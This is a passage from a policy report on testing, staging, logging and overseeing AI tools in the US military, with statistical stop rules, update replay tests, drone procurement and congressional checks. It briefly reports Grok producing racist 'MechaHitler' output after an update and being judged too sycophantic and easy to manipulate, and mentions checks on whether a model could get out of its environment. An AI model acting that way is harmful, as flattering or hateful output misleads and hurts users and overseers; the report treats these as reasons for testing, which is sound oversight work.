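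| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | None: the fallback works | Continue |
| 20% | 26% | Too few people for the full workload | Return the analysts who went elsewhere |
| 26% | 26% | Lost skill or attention, or harder conditions | Give the analysts unfamiliar clips from before the pilot |

In the last case, testing the analysts on the old clips shows whether their skill has declined. If they miss about 20% of the vehicles, their skill is intact and the new video is harder. If they miss 26%, they have become worse and need a regular shift without the boxes. Using old clips also closes the loophole in the threshold, because the video is from the same period as the baseline.

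The drill gives patrols worse information for two days, and a commander may object to that. Suppose the software cuts misses from 20% to 15% on the half of the clips that have boxes. If it is switched off for 48 hours, teams will miss about 50 more vehicles out of 2,000. If the fallback has slipped, so that teams working by eye now miss 26%, they will miss about 170 more. But in a real withdrawal, those teams would overlook 60 more vehicles every day than teams that still miss 20%. If the drill leads the Army to repair the fallback, it will have prevented more misses than it caused after three days without the tool, and the Pentagon has been without Claude for much longer than that.

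During heavy fighting, even this may be too much. The Army can then switch four teams at a time back to the old system and work through all 24 in six rounds, so that most patrols always have the usual reports. This is slower and won't reveal a problem that appears only when everyone needs the old system at once.

Week three is also early for measuring lost skill. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell over three months, so a second drill in week 12, just before the colonel decides, would be more informative. That drill matters even more if the Army then gives the teams boxes on every clip, because they will no longer get practice from the clips that the coin toss left without boxes.

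The shortest version still worth doing takes one team off the software for one day. It requires half a day from a technician, a full day from an observer, and half a day from an outside reviewer to check the team's eight or so clips, for a total of two person-days. With only about 42 vehicles, the Army could detect a rise in the miss rate to 40% or more, but not a rise to 26%. It would also learn whether anyone knows how to turn the software off, whether the old viewer still opens, and whether the analysts who used to do this work are still there.

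## Widening use in stages and re-testing after updates

Suppose the vehicle software does well in the pilot, and on day 90 the colonel signs the decision to widen its use. All 24 teams already have the software, so wider use means boxes on every clip instead of half. Twice as many reports then depend on the software, and analysts no longer practice by eye. The pilot's result is good evidence about how this will work, but nobody has yet measured the teams' work with boxes on every clip.

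The Army can widen the use in steps, giving boxes on every clip to six teams, then 12, then all 24. For each step, it needs to write down which results would allow the next step and which would send the teams back. The remaining teams keep using the coin toss until their turn, so the Army can still measure how many vehicles analysts miss by eye in the same weather. The colonel should draw the six teams by lot and make sure at least one of them watches dusty roads, because results from six volunteer teams working under clear skies would come from easy conditions and predict very little.

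### The cost of looking early

During each step, somebody will want to see the numbers every week, but checking them that often makes a false result more likely. If the boxes make no difference to the work, a single test at the 5% level will wrongly show a difference one time in 20. Someone who checks five times at equal intervals, and stops at the first significant result, will report a false difference about 14% of the time. Five separate experiments would raise the chance to 23%, but repeated checks raise it less because they share much of their data.

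This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose an officer checks the figures every Friday, finds no significant improvement for three weeks, then finds one in the fourth and reports it. The colonel approves the next step before anyone can see whether the difference shrinks again in the fifth week.

The Army can avoid this by looking at the results only once, or by requiring stronger evidence at each look. If it plans five looks and accepts only a result that chance alone would produce at most 1.6% of the time, the overall risk of being misled by chance stays at about 5%. That works for the miss rate, but not for errors so serious that nobody should wait for the next planned look.

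### A stop rule for serious errors

In 1943, Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed a method that lets testers check the results after each case. The US military wanted to test munitions without using up more than necessary.

In the vehicle example, the serious error is a report that calls an ambulance a military vehicle. The Army first names two error rates. It would accept 1% and would not accept 3%. It also allows a 5% risk of stopping acceptable software and a 5% risk of clearing unacceptable software. After *n* ambulances with *e* errors, the reviewer calculates

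*R* = (0.03 ÷ 0.01)ᵉ × (0.97 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵉ

*R* is the probability of this record at a 3% error rate divided by its probability at a 1% error rate. Each error triples *R*, and each correct report lowers it by about 2%. If *R* reaches 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, the step stops. If *R* falls to 1/19, the step passes. While *R* is between those values, the reviewer scores another ambulance.

With no errors, *R* first drops below 1/19 at case 145. Three errors in the first 20 cases give *R* = 27 × (0.97 ÷ 0.99)¹⁷ ≈ 19.1, which is just enough to stop.

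| Errors so far | The step clears at case | The latest error stops the step if it comes by case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 145 | – |
| 1 | 200 | Never |
| 2 | 254 | Never |
| 3 | 309 | 20 |
| 4 | 364 | 75 |
| 5 | 419 | 129 |

A fixed-size test with the same risks would need about 500 cases. Wald's test needs roughly 300 on average if the true rate is 1%, and roughly 200 if it is 3%. It needs the most, nearly 400 on average, when the true rate is between the two, so the plan should include a cap. For example, if a step has not cleared after 60 days, use stays at its current stage until the colonel decides what to do.

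Clearing a step with 145 error-free cases excludes only error rates above about 2%, which is why the entry gate needed 299 to exclude rates above 1%. Two errors in the first two cases do not stop the step, which many commanders would find hard to accept. Someone should read every error when it happens and pause the step if the cause is obvious and likely to recur, whatever the value of *R*.

The teams film 2,000 ambulances in 90 days, or about 22 a day, and that sets the pace:

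| Teams with boxes on every clip | Ambulances per day | Days to score 145 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 5.6 | 26 |
| 12 | 11 | 13 |
| 24 | 22 | 7 |

A small first step limits the harm from a fault but also slows learning. The count starts again at each step because the new teams may work in different conditions.

As in the coin-toss comparison, an outside reviewer has to score the cases, because one disputed report can decide whether the software stays on. The reviewer watches the original video without boxes and writes down the ambulances they find before opening the team's report. Checking only the vehicles that the report calls ambulances would miss the error the Army fears, which is an ambulance labeled as a military truck. The reviewer takes cases in the order the drones filmed them and counts repeated sightings of one ambulance as a single case.

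Six teams produce about 50 ten-minute clips a day, more than one person can watch in a shift, and 24 teams would need at least four reviewers. The Army can save most of the reviewing time by having a competing product flag anything that might be an ambulance and a reviewer decide whether it is one. The reviewer should still watch a random sample of the remaining clips, because both products can miss the same vehicle.

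### The Drone Dominance Program

The Pentagon is buying small attack drones in stages. The Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* describes a two-year, $1.1 billion program with four phases. In each phase, companies compete in a fly-off called a Gauntlet, and the department then orders drones from the winners. Orders are to grow from 30,000 to 150,000 drones per phase while the target price falls from $5,000 to about $3,000 each. The department intends to field more than 200,000 AI-enabled drones by 2027. One winning model, the Archer AI from the startup Neros, can fly itself to a target its operator has selected.

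Gauntlet 1 took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, military operators had two hours of training before they used drones to attack fixed targets, up to 6.6 miles away in the open or 1.2 miles away in an urban area. Each company's score combined the results of those two missions, the operators' ratings and the company's estimated production capacity. Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* reports that about 60 operators took part, and that their answers to the question "Would you take this drone to battle?" correlated with all the other data. Operators answered right after flying, so their answers may partly reflect whether the drone had just hit its target.

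Eleven companies won orders in the first test of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program. Officials sensibly called the ranking only "a snapshot of how the invited vendors performed" on missions that troops had designed, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026). They planned to order 30,000 drones for about $150 million. DroneXL (2026) reported that jamming and the loss of GPS would come in the harder second test. The department therefore committed to tens of thousands of drones before the competition had tested them against jamming, which any capable opponent would use. There was a case for ordering early, since troops can train with imperfect drones and the factories needed orders to grow.

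Gauntlet 2 had better checks between stages. Under the plan described in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, companies would first fly a qualifier with their own pilots and at their own expense. Those that advanced would have to deliver 120 drones on time or face disqualification, and military operators would then fly the drones. The qualifier drew 49 companies, and 19 reached the final at Fort Carson, Colorado. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone. All 11 types that flew the long-distance missions reached 15 kilometers. Officials said that only 24% of drones in Gauntlet 1 had reached 10 kilometers.

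The drones probably improved, but by less than those two figures suggest. Gauntlet 2's qualifier had already eliminated the weaker entrants. The newer figure also counts a type of drone as having "made it" to 15 kilometers if it got there once in dozens of sorties, while the older figure may count individual drones. The share of sorties that reached the target, measured the same way in both events, would show how much the drones improved. The announcement also omitted how often a drone's automatic guidance locked onto the wrong object, which matters more for an AI weapon than its range.

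The second order followed quickly. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, reports that by 25 August the 11 companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the program's order tracker, and only three companies had finished. All the drones were due within four and a half months, but more than five had passed. Roblin blames a shortage of parts made outside China. Every drone from three of the companies, including the top scorer, was still awaiting inspection. In September the department announced plans to buy about 60,000 more.

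The competition clearly decided which companies the Pentagon would buy from. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, reports that higher-ranked companies receive larger orders, with 14,000 drones coming from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy. But the results had little visible influence on the total number ordered. Before Gauntlet 2 began, a senior official had said that the department would order 60,000 drones in September. A ranking always produces a winner, even if none of the entrants is good enough, so it cannot replace a minimum standard. When officials announced the larger purchase, they cited the fly-off, not units' experience with the earlier drones.

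Still, this design is much better than a single decision to buy 200,000 drones. Only three of Gauntlet 1's 11 winners made either of Gauntlet 2's leaderboards, as did three companies that had won nothing in the first round. Skycutter, the British company that came first in March, fell to fourth in long-range strikes. Being able to drop earlier winners keeps the Pentagon's choice of suppliers reversible. Gauntlet 3 should follow in the spring of 2027, and the Pentagon could make it a real condition for larger purchases by publishing beforehand the share of delivered drones that must work in ordinary units and the smaller quantity it will buy if too few do.

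Repeated competitions leave another gap, because a unit may receive a different version of a drone from the one that won. Testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes winning companies improving their drones every week or month. These updates keep the drones useful against an enemy who adapts.

### When the model changes

An AI model can change more often than a drone and with fewer outward signs. A new version may have the same name and interface but different faults, so for testing purposes it is a new tool. Hegseth's 30-day directive could bring a new version every month. But the Department of War told CDAO to set up a schedule with vendors that "enables" deployment within 30 days, so a unit that tests each new version before switching, or takes every third one, can reasonably argue that it is complying.

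The easiest useful test is to replay stored cases through the old and new versions of the software. By day 90, the Army's reviewers have marked about 800 clips during the entry gate, the coin-toss comparison and the two drills, and marking another 200 takes less than two weeks. A technician then runs all 1,000 through both versions. A clip counts as wrong if the software misses or mislabels any vehicle in it.

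Suppose the new version gets 40 clips right that the old one got wrong, and gets 20 wrong that the old one got right. On the other 940, both are right or both are wrong, so those clips cannot show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, the 60 changed clips should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

(40 − 20)² ÷ (40 + 20) ≈ 6.67

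Luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time. The new version is very probably better overall.

The new version may still be the wrong one to install. Someone has to spend a few hours checking whether the 20 new errors share a type. If they involve 20 different sheds and shadows, the Army should be pleased with the update. If 15 of them are ambulances that the software now calls military, the Army has exchanged some harmless errors for dangerous ones, and the test result doesn't justify installing the update. Fortune (2025) described an extreme example in which a July 2025 update caused Grok to make racist comments and call itself "MechaHitler". An average score over thousands of ordinary questions could have missed that completely. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed a change in the instructions around the model rather than the model itself, so a unit should also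 replay its cases after instructions change.

Small losses can also accumulate. If two versions differ on 60 of 1,000 clips, and the new one gets 37 of those wrong and 23 right, the difference is not statistically significant, although the new version makes 14 more errors. Six such updates in a row could lower accuracy by more than eight percentage points without any one of them showing a significant drop. The technician should therefore compare every new version with the one that passed the pilot, as well as with the one it replaces.

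Stored clips also become outdated, because they cannot show a camouflage net the enemy started using last week. The Army should replace about a tenth of the clips every month and, as with the entry gate, withhold them from the company.

After the replay, three of the 24 teams use the new version for a week while the old one runs on the same video with its results hidden. Because a computer can't tell which version is right, it counts how often they disagree. Suppose their results differed on 80 of the 1,000 stored clips, including some that both got wrong in different ways. Three teams produce about 175 clips in a week, so the Army would expect around 14 disagreements. If the count reaches 25, or if the new version crashes or falls behind the video, the system automatically switches the three teams back to the old version and alerts the technician. Chance alone would bring the count to 25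 less than 1% of the time. If the versions disagreed twice as often on live video as on stored clips, the count would reach 25 about three times in four.

Automatic return requires an older version that is still installed and still starts. That version is the software layer of the rollback plan. The contract must also bar the company from updating the software without the Army's approval. Otherwise, the company could send a new model to all 24 teams overnight, without a smaller release first.

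None of this replaces fresh evidence about rare, serious errors. To exclude an error rate above 1% for every monthly version, reviewers would have to score 299 new ambulances in 30 days, or ten a day, and find no errors. The teams film 22 a day, so this is possible, but the result would arrive just as the next version did. The replay and the small release are probably enough for traffic reports, with a full test once or twice a year. They are not enough for target nomination, where a unit that can't score ten cases a day should keep a tested version for longer.

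### ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. Almost all the public evidence behind that step was about security. Work on the military version of ChatGPT had begun in February. A former defense official told Tucker that one agency builds the environment for such a model while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. The official called the process "arduous".

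The evidence that the models do staff work well is much weaker. In its announcements, the Department of War said that ChatGPT "accelerates routine tasks" and promised "immediate productivity gains" from Grok, but it gave no measurements for either. An official told Tucker that they preferred Gemini for searches and ChatGPT for text. That impression is plausible, and the department could test it in a few days by running 200 ordinary tasks with known answers through all three models.

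After the department signed its 2025 contracts with these companies, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that testing usually takes much longer than those awards had taken. More than a year had passed by the launch, so lack of time is no longer a good explanation for the missing results.

Grok in particular needed such tests. Futurism relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the government's procurement agency considered Grok too easy to manipulate and too sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with its user. In March, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter objecting that the Pentagon had reportedly ignored such concerns when it gave Grok access to classified systems. The report and the letter both concerned an earlier version and a different approval, and the model may well have improved by August. Testers could easily check by asking 100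 questions twice, once neutrally and once while insisting on a wrong answer, and counting how often the model gives in.

The department did make the change easy to reverse, because it added models without removing Gemini. A user who dislikes ChatGPT can switch back to Gemini in seconds. Officials also told Tucker that they don't want to use the portal's models for combat, which keeps most errors correctable. Lopez points out in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". This helps if the models make different mistakes, but models trained on much of the same text tend to share errors, and users are more likely to believe a wrong answer when three models agree on it.

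The launch was not staged. More than three million people could use both ChatGPT and Grok from the start, so if staff work improved in September, nobody could tell which model was responsible. The department could have randomly assigned ChatGPT to half the commands and Grok to the other half for a month, and everyone would still have had Gemini. The announcements also don't specify a version of either model. When a company replaces the model behind the name, users may notice only that their answers have changed.

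The shortest useful check of an update takes one and a half person-days. A technician spends half a day running the 100 clips from the entry gate through both versions and giving the new version to one team, with the old version ready to restart. An analyst spends a day reviewing every clip on which the versions differ and watching the team work. A hundred clips are too few to show whether the new version is slightly better or worse. But if it has a new fault that affects one clip in 20, there is a 99% chance that the analyst will see it before the update reaches the other 23 teams.

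## Keeping records that outlast the pilot

The Army can replay old clips through a new version of the software only because somebody kept the clips and wrote down which vehicles were in them. The records will matter even more after the pilot, when the colonel may have moved to another post, the company may have replaced the model twice, and another unit may be about to buy a similar tool.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Israeli records exposed a fault in the Patriot batteries that American troops relied on. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders did not use their portable ones because they feared that a recorder could shut the system down. Israeli commanders used portable recorders, and their data showed that Patriot lost some accuracy after running for eight hours, as GAO reported in 1992. The cause was a tiny rounding error in the system's timekeeping, which grew the longer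 the computer ran. The Army corrected the software, but the new version reached Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 26 February, a day after a Scud missile hit a barracks there and killed 28 American soldiers. When the Scud arrived, the Patriot battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and its radar was searching the wrong part of the sky.

The American commanders' fear was reasonable, but the Army could have settled the matter by testing a recorder on one battery before the war. The entry gate for an AI tool should likewise include a run with logging switched on, to make sure that a full disk cannot stop the software.

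### The log for one clip

A log needs six items: the model version, the input, the output, what the user did, what turned out to be true, and every switch-off and near miss. A near miss is an error that somebody caught before it did harm. This is the minimum for one clip in the vehicle pilot:

| Item | Entry for clip 4117 |
| --- | --- |
| Model version | Version 2.3, with its settings; the coin toss put the boxes on |
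| Input | Ten minutes of video of a dusty road, 12 June, 14:00, and where the file is stored |
| Output | Six boxes: four trucks, a shed, and an ambulance with the label "military" |
| What the analyst did | Removed the box on the shed, corrected the ambulance's label, added a truck that had no box, and reported six vehicles after 14 minutes |
| What turned out to be true | Seven vehicles, according to an outside reviewer on 3 July |
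| Switch-offs and near misses | The analyst first accepted the ambulance's label; the boxes froze for 40 seconds, and the analyst restarted the software |

The software missed two of the seven vehicles, and the team missed one. If the Army had kept only the report and the reviewer's count, nobody would know that the analyst had found a truck the software missed, or that an ambulance had almost been recorded in a database as a military vehicle.

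The computer can fill in the first three items and most of the fourth, so the analyst needs to type only when there is an incident. The version should include any instructions that the company or the unit gives the model. If Maven's records include the version, they would show exactly when planners stopped relying on Claude. The time an analyst spends on a clip is also worth recording, because an investigation like the one into the Minab strike would need it.

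The Department of Defense's manual on operational tests of AI already requires test organizations to track changes to models and data by version and to document unexpected outcomes in operations. But a small pilot may have no test organization, so its plan should name someone to keep these records.

### Finding out what was true

War makes the fifth item the hardest. Nobody can safely visit a road behind enemy lines, an explosion destroys much of the evidence, and a truck that no one reported usually does not appear in the records.

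Patriot's record against Scuds in 1991 is still uncertain for this reason. The Army's project manager said that it had succeeded against 70% of them. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), delivered as testimony to Congress, found that two of the main documents behind that figure did not support it. Five months later, GAO reported that only about 9% of engagements had strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as Patriot fragments in a Scud, and that another 16% had weaker evidence. Patriot may have destroyed many more, but the Army had not collected the data needed to determine how many. A lack of damage on the ground was poor evidence that Patriot had destroyed a warhead, because inspectors had not searched every site equally well.

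Other weapons had the same problem. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many claims about stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and laser-guided bombs in that war were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

Evidence about what worked sometimes arrives only after a campaign ends. *Scud War, Round Three*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that United Nations inspectors visited Iraqi facilities after the 1991 Gulf War, and their findings suggested that air attacks had hurt the Scud force less than expected. These findings came too late for the commanders in that war but could help whoever planned the next campaign. The fifth item should therefore stay open for months, and each answer needs a date and a source.

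Until then, the entry should read "unknown", because treating unchecked cases as successes can badly distort the measured error rate. Suppose the teams identify 1,000 vehicles. Patrols later confirm 180 identifications and find 20 wrong, while nobody checks the other 800. The error rate is 2% if the Army counts the unchecked cases as correct, and 10% if it leaves them out. The true rate could be anything from 2% to 82%.

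Scoring a random sample narrows this range quickly. If a reviewer checks 100 of the 800 and finds five wrong, the best estimate for all 1,000 is 6%, and the plausible range is roughly 3% to 11%. But the reviewer works from the same video as the analysts and cannot see a truck under a net. Reports from patrols can reveal such trucks, but patrols do not choose their roads at random. The Army should record the two kinds of evidence separately.

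### Storage, secrecy and fear of the log

This pilot produces little enough data to keep all of it. The 24 teams together review about 200 clips a day, or 18,000 in 90 days. If the software saves the position of each box once a second, the log might take 200 kilobytes per clip, or less than 4 gigabytes in total. The video would take about 7 terabytes at a typical quality, which fits on one or two hard drives. A larger program that cannot keep everything should keep records of all its incidents and a random sample of the rest, because records of incidents alone cannot be used to estimate how often they happen.

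Secrecy is harder to handle. The full log has to be at least as secret as the video, and a collection of records may be more sensitive than any one of them. The miss rate in dust should probably stay secret too, since an enemy who knew it would drive in dust. But other units can learn a lot from facts that reveal nothing sensitive, such as a missing contract clause or an old viewer that no longer opened. The Army should put these on a separate page and have a security officer clear it for the widest possible audience.

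Analysts may also fear that a supervisor will use the log to rate or punish them. Analysts who fear this will stop reporting near misses, and some will accept every box so that they can blame the software for errors. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots about their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalize a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident.

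The Army can make a similar promise. The log identifies analysts by code, the key stays with someone outside their chain of command, and supervisors see only results for the whole pilot. Colleagues in a team of three will easily guess who is behind a code, so results for single teams should stay private too. Analysts who want to improve can see their own figures.

The promise cannot cover deliberate misconduct or an investigation into civilian deaths, and the Army should tell analysts this before the pilot starts. A log can also protect them. If the software showed no warning, the log is the best proof that an analyst did not ignore one.

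### What four agencies did not write down

Few agencies collect even the simple, unclassified lessons. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases, involving 44 contracts and agreements, by the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI. Officials explained that no policy required them to, which GAO confirmed by reading the policies.

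GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they cannot show how common each problem is. But the policy gap affected each agency as a whole. White House guidance from April 2025 says agencies should share tools, good practices and contract language through a central online repository, though the agencies had little to put in it. In September 2025, the Pentagon was reportedly still developing the standard AI contract clauses that were part of a 2022 strategy.

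People can learn as much from failed tools as from successful ones, but they have less reason to write about the failures. In January 2023, the Department of Veterans Affairs retired software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Nobody documented the lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

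The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of Homeland Security, used AI to assess disaster damage from aerial images. Its staff noticed that the model was poor at telling different types of dwellings apart, and they told the vendor but did not record the problem. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months. Colleagues using the same contract elsewhere would have had to discover the weakness themselves.

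Maven's managers at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the program, learned from their mistakes. The Pentagon had first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities quickly, so the managers could not hold vendors to their weekly deliveries. They later added performance measures and more specific terms on data, and gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before buying more. Other Pentagon offices could have used this experience from the start, but no policy required anyone to share it.

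### Contract terms that keep the evidence

Maven's managers also struggled to decide which data and intellectual property rights they needed so that other companies could compete later. They met for two days with lawyers, program staff and contracting staff, and still wanted more training on the contract clauses afterwards.

FEMA had a different problem with a generative AI tool that helped communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. A new contract would have taken too long to meet FEMA's deadlines, so the agency used an existing one, which limited the terms it could add. As a result, FEMA could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award in order to improve it.

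These terms would have prevented most of the trouble. They are plain-language sketches that a contract lawyer would need to adapt.

| Problem | Contract term |
| --- | --- |
| Maven: unclear which rights would keep competition open | The government owns the images it supplies and all labels, outputs and logs made from them, and may give them to any other company. The vendor keeps its model but documents the interfaces. |
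| FEMA's planning tool: no required tests after the award | The vendor tests every new version on cases the agency chooses, delivers the results, and corrects serious faults before the agency pays for the next period. |
| FEMA's damage images: no right to share the results | The agency may share outputs with any federal, state or local partner. |

A vendor may charge more for wide rights or decline to bid. But the first term leaves the model with the vendor, and officials on some of the more established programs told GAO that owning the data matters more than owning the algorithm. For the planning tool, the existing contract had to include the term before FEMA needed it. Without it, FEMA's staff could have tested the tool themselves by comparing its drafts with finished plans, if they had the time and access. By February 2026 FEMA had retired both tools, so any lessons its staff did not write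 down now depend on their memories.

In the vehicle pilot, the Army needs the first two terms and the right to run its own hidden clips through the software at any time. The Pentagon and the other three agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to require the collection of lessons, but a pilot manager can write one page of lessons without waiting for the new policy.

### Test data in a contractor's hands

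Records are useful only if people can get to them. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, manages the Pentagon's raw test data under contract. CBS News reported that the May 2025 memo in which Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff also ended all contractor support to the office, including the institute's. The work stoppage disrupted DOT&E's access to the data for about two months, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). A letter released by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), which quotes GAO's briefing slides, adds that this made work harder for officers covering for departed colleagues. Those officers probably needed the records most, because they could no longer ask the people who knew the programs.

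The data survived, and a research center may well look after it better than an office whose staff change every few years. But access depended on a support contract that one memo could end. GAO asked whether the Pentagon should develop its own repository. A cheaper safeguard would be to keep a second copy on a government system and include a contract clause that keeps the contractor's archive readable for six months after the contract ends.

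### The annual reports that left the public site

DOT&E has long published annual reports on how major weapons performed in tests. On 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of these reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". It said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* The reports moved to an internal site that requires a military access card.

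The danger is real, and AI makes such profiles easier to compile. But the reports had been public for years, so any serious adversary could already have copies. In mid-August, anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open many of them, and POGO has posted its own collection. The Pentagon's argument is stronger for future reports, but an official did not tell Responsible Statecraft whether those would be public.

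The law also requires an unclassified version of the annual report with no restrictions on distribution, and another statute requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress online. Critics see the removal as part of an effort to reduce oversight while the department asks for record budgets, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

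The Pentagon took down DOT&E's reports after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tom Christie, who then ran the office, later told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking had been "why advertise that our weapons don't work". The office eventually posted the reports for fiscal years 1999 to 2009, according to POGO's *The Pentagon Director of Test and Evaluation Annual Report for FY2010*. Breaking Defense (2022) found that DOT&E later left details of 22 programs out of a public report.

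Anyone who may need to judge a military program should save its public reports on the day they appear, because a long series of reports can show things that a single report can't. For example, only someone with both the 2004 report and the later ones could see how long DOT&E's advice on Patriot exercises had not been fully carried out.

The Army can protect the vehicle pilot's records in much the same way, by keeping one copy of the log with the teams' headquarters and another with an office that does not answer to the colonel, both in an open format. Once a year, someone at the second office can open a few entries to check that they are still readable.

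The shortest useful version of these records takes one and a half person-days. A technician spends half a day making the software save its version, the clip number and the boxes to a text file. During the pilot, analysts add a line to this log whenever they switch the software off or catch a serious error, and the outside reviewer adds what was actually in the clips that the comparison already covers. At the end, the technician and one analyst spend half a day writing a page on what worked, what failed and which contract term they wish they'd had. They send the page and the log to the second office before either changes posts.

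## Who may waive a test and who still checks

The Army wrote the rules for its vehicle pilot itself, so a senior enough officer can waive them. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can also waive most Pentagon rules on testing AI, because its authority covers any requirement that does not come from a statute. The memo that created the Board does not require it to publish its waivers, explain them or set end dates for them.

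### Which checks come from Congress

| Check | Source of the rule | Can the Board waive it? | Does it cover the vehicle pilot? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational test before full-rate production of a major program | Statute | No | No |
| DOT&E's oversight of major programs | Statute | No | Only if DOT&E or the Secretary designates the software as a major program |
| Assessment of major AI systems (section 1533) | Statute, but the department writes the standards | No | No, it has too few users |
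| Security policy for AI systems (section 1512) | Statute orders the policy, and the department writes it | Not the policy as a whole, but probably single rules in it | Yes |
| Review of autonomous weapons (Directive 3000.09) | Policy | Unclear; the directive leaves waivers to the deputy secretary | No |
| Notice to Congress of such a waiver (section 1061) | Statute | No | No |
| Manual on operational tests of AI | Policy | Yes | Yes |
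| The pilot's plan, entry gate and stop rules | The Army's own decision | No need: the Army can drop them itself | Yes |

The numbered sections belong to the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1533, whose text is in the AGORA database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025), applies most broadly. It requires a team from across the department to write a standard method for assessing AI models by 1 June 2027. The department must then assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028. A system is major if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or the department's business, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm.

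GenAI.mil and Maven probably have enough users to qualify. The vehicle software does not, since 24 teams of three have only 72 analysts. A targeting aid for a cell of 20 wouldn't qualify either. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warn in *The NDAA* that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. Counting users is a reasonable way to find tools that will be hard to withdraw, but not those whose errors nobody can undo.

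Congress also set no minimum performance standard. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, because a standard written into law can quickly go out of date. The value of the assessment therefore depends on who writes it. The law puts CDAO's chief in charge of the team. Hegseth's memo also requires CDAO to report every month on how fast AI projects deploy, and CDAO answers to the Under Secretary who runs the Barrier Removal Board. The Board cannot cancel the assessment, but officials whose main task is speed will decide how hard it is to pass. The law does not require the team to include DOT&E, though the Secretary may add it.

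The deadlines are also long. GenAI.mil will have been in use for two years before the first assessment is due, and on Hegseth's 30-day schedule its models could change two dozen times by then.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists several other, narrower sections. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all the department's AI, covering risks such as data poisoning and unauthorized access. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy was due within 180 days, which means mid-June 2026. Section 1507 bars the Secretary from eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests unless he first sends Congress a certification. Section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for the officials who grant authority to operate for cloud services. It is the most promising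 model for other checks because it shortens the wait and keeps the review.

Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an "urgent military need". Section 1061 now requires the department to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that nobody has to tell Congress if a waiver runs past its expected end.

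The 2027 defense bill could change some of this. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. POGO (2026) reported that the bill passed the House by 216 votes to 212 in July and that, as of mid-September, negotiators were about to start merging it with the Senate's version. The Senate's version covers autonomous weapons in much more detail but, according to Basumallik and colleagues, does not directly address the waiver process.

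Congress still has to follow up on the deadlines it sets. The 2026 act gave the department until 1 April to create a steering committee on advanced AI, and at the end of June no public material showed whether the committee existed.

### Why Congress wanted a separate tester

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, after soldiers' M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun kept failing its tests, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties in 1986, after unrealistic tests of how well the Bradley armored vehicle survived attack.

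The reasoning was that officials who buy a weapon want it to succeed, and their careers may depend on delivering it, so somebody else should judge whether it works.

But DOT&E can't stop a program. The Missile Defense Agency fielded its interceptors without completing many of the office's recommendations. DOT&E's reports make a difference when they reach someone who controls the money, as when Congress refused most of the funds for more IVAS headsets. IVAS was a middle-tier program, a type that DOT&E now seldom oversees.

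### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate every function that was redundant or not required by statute, and to cut its civilian staff. GAO published the number of authorized civilian posts in June 2026:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
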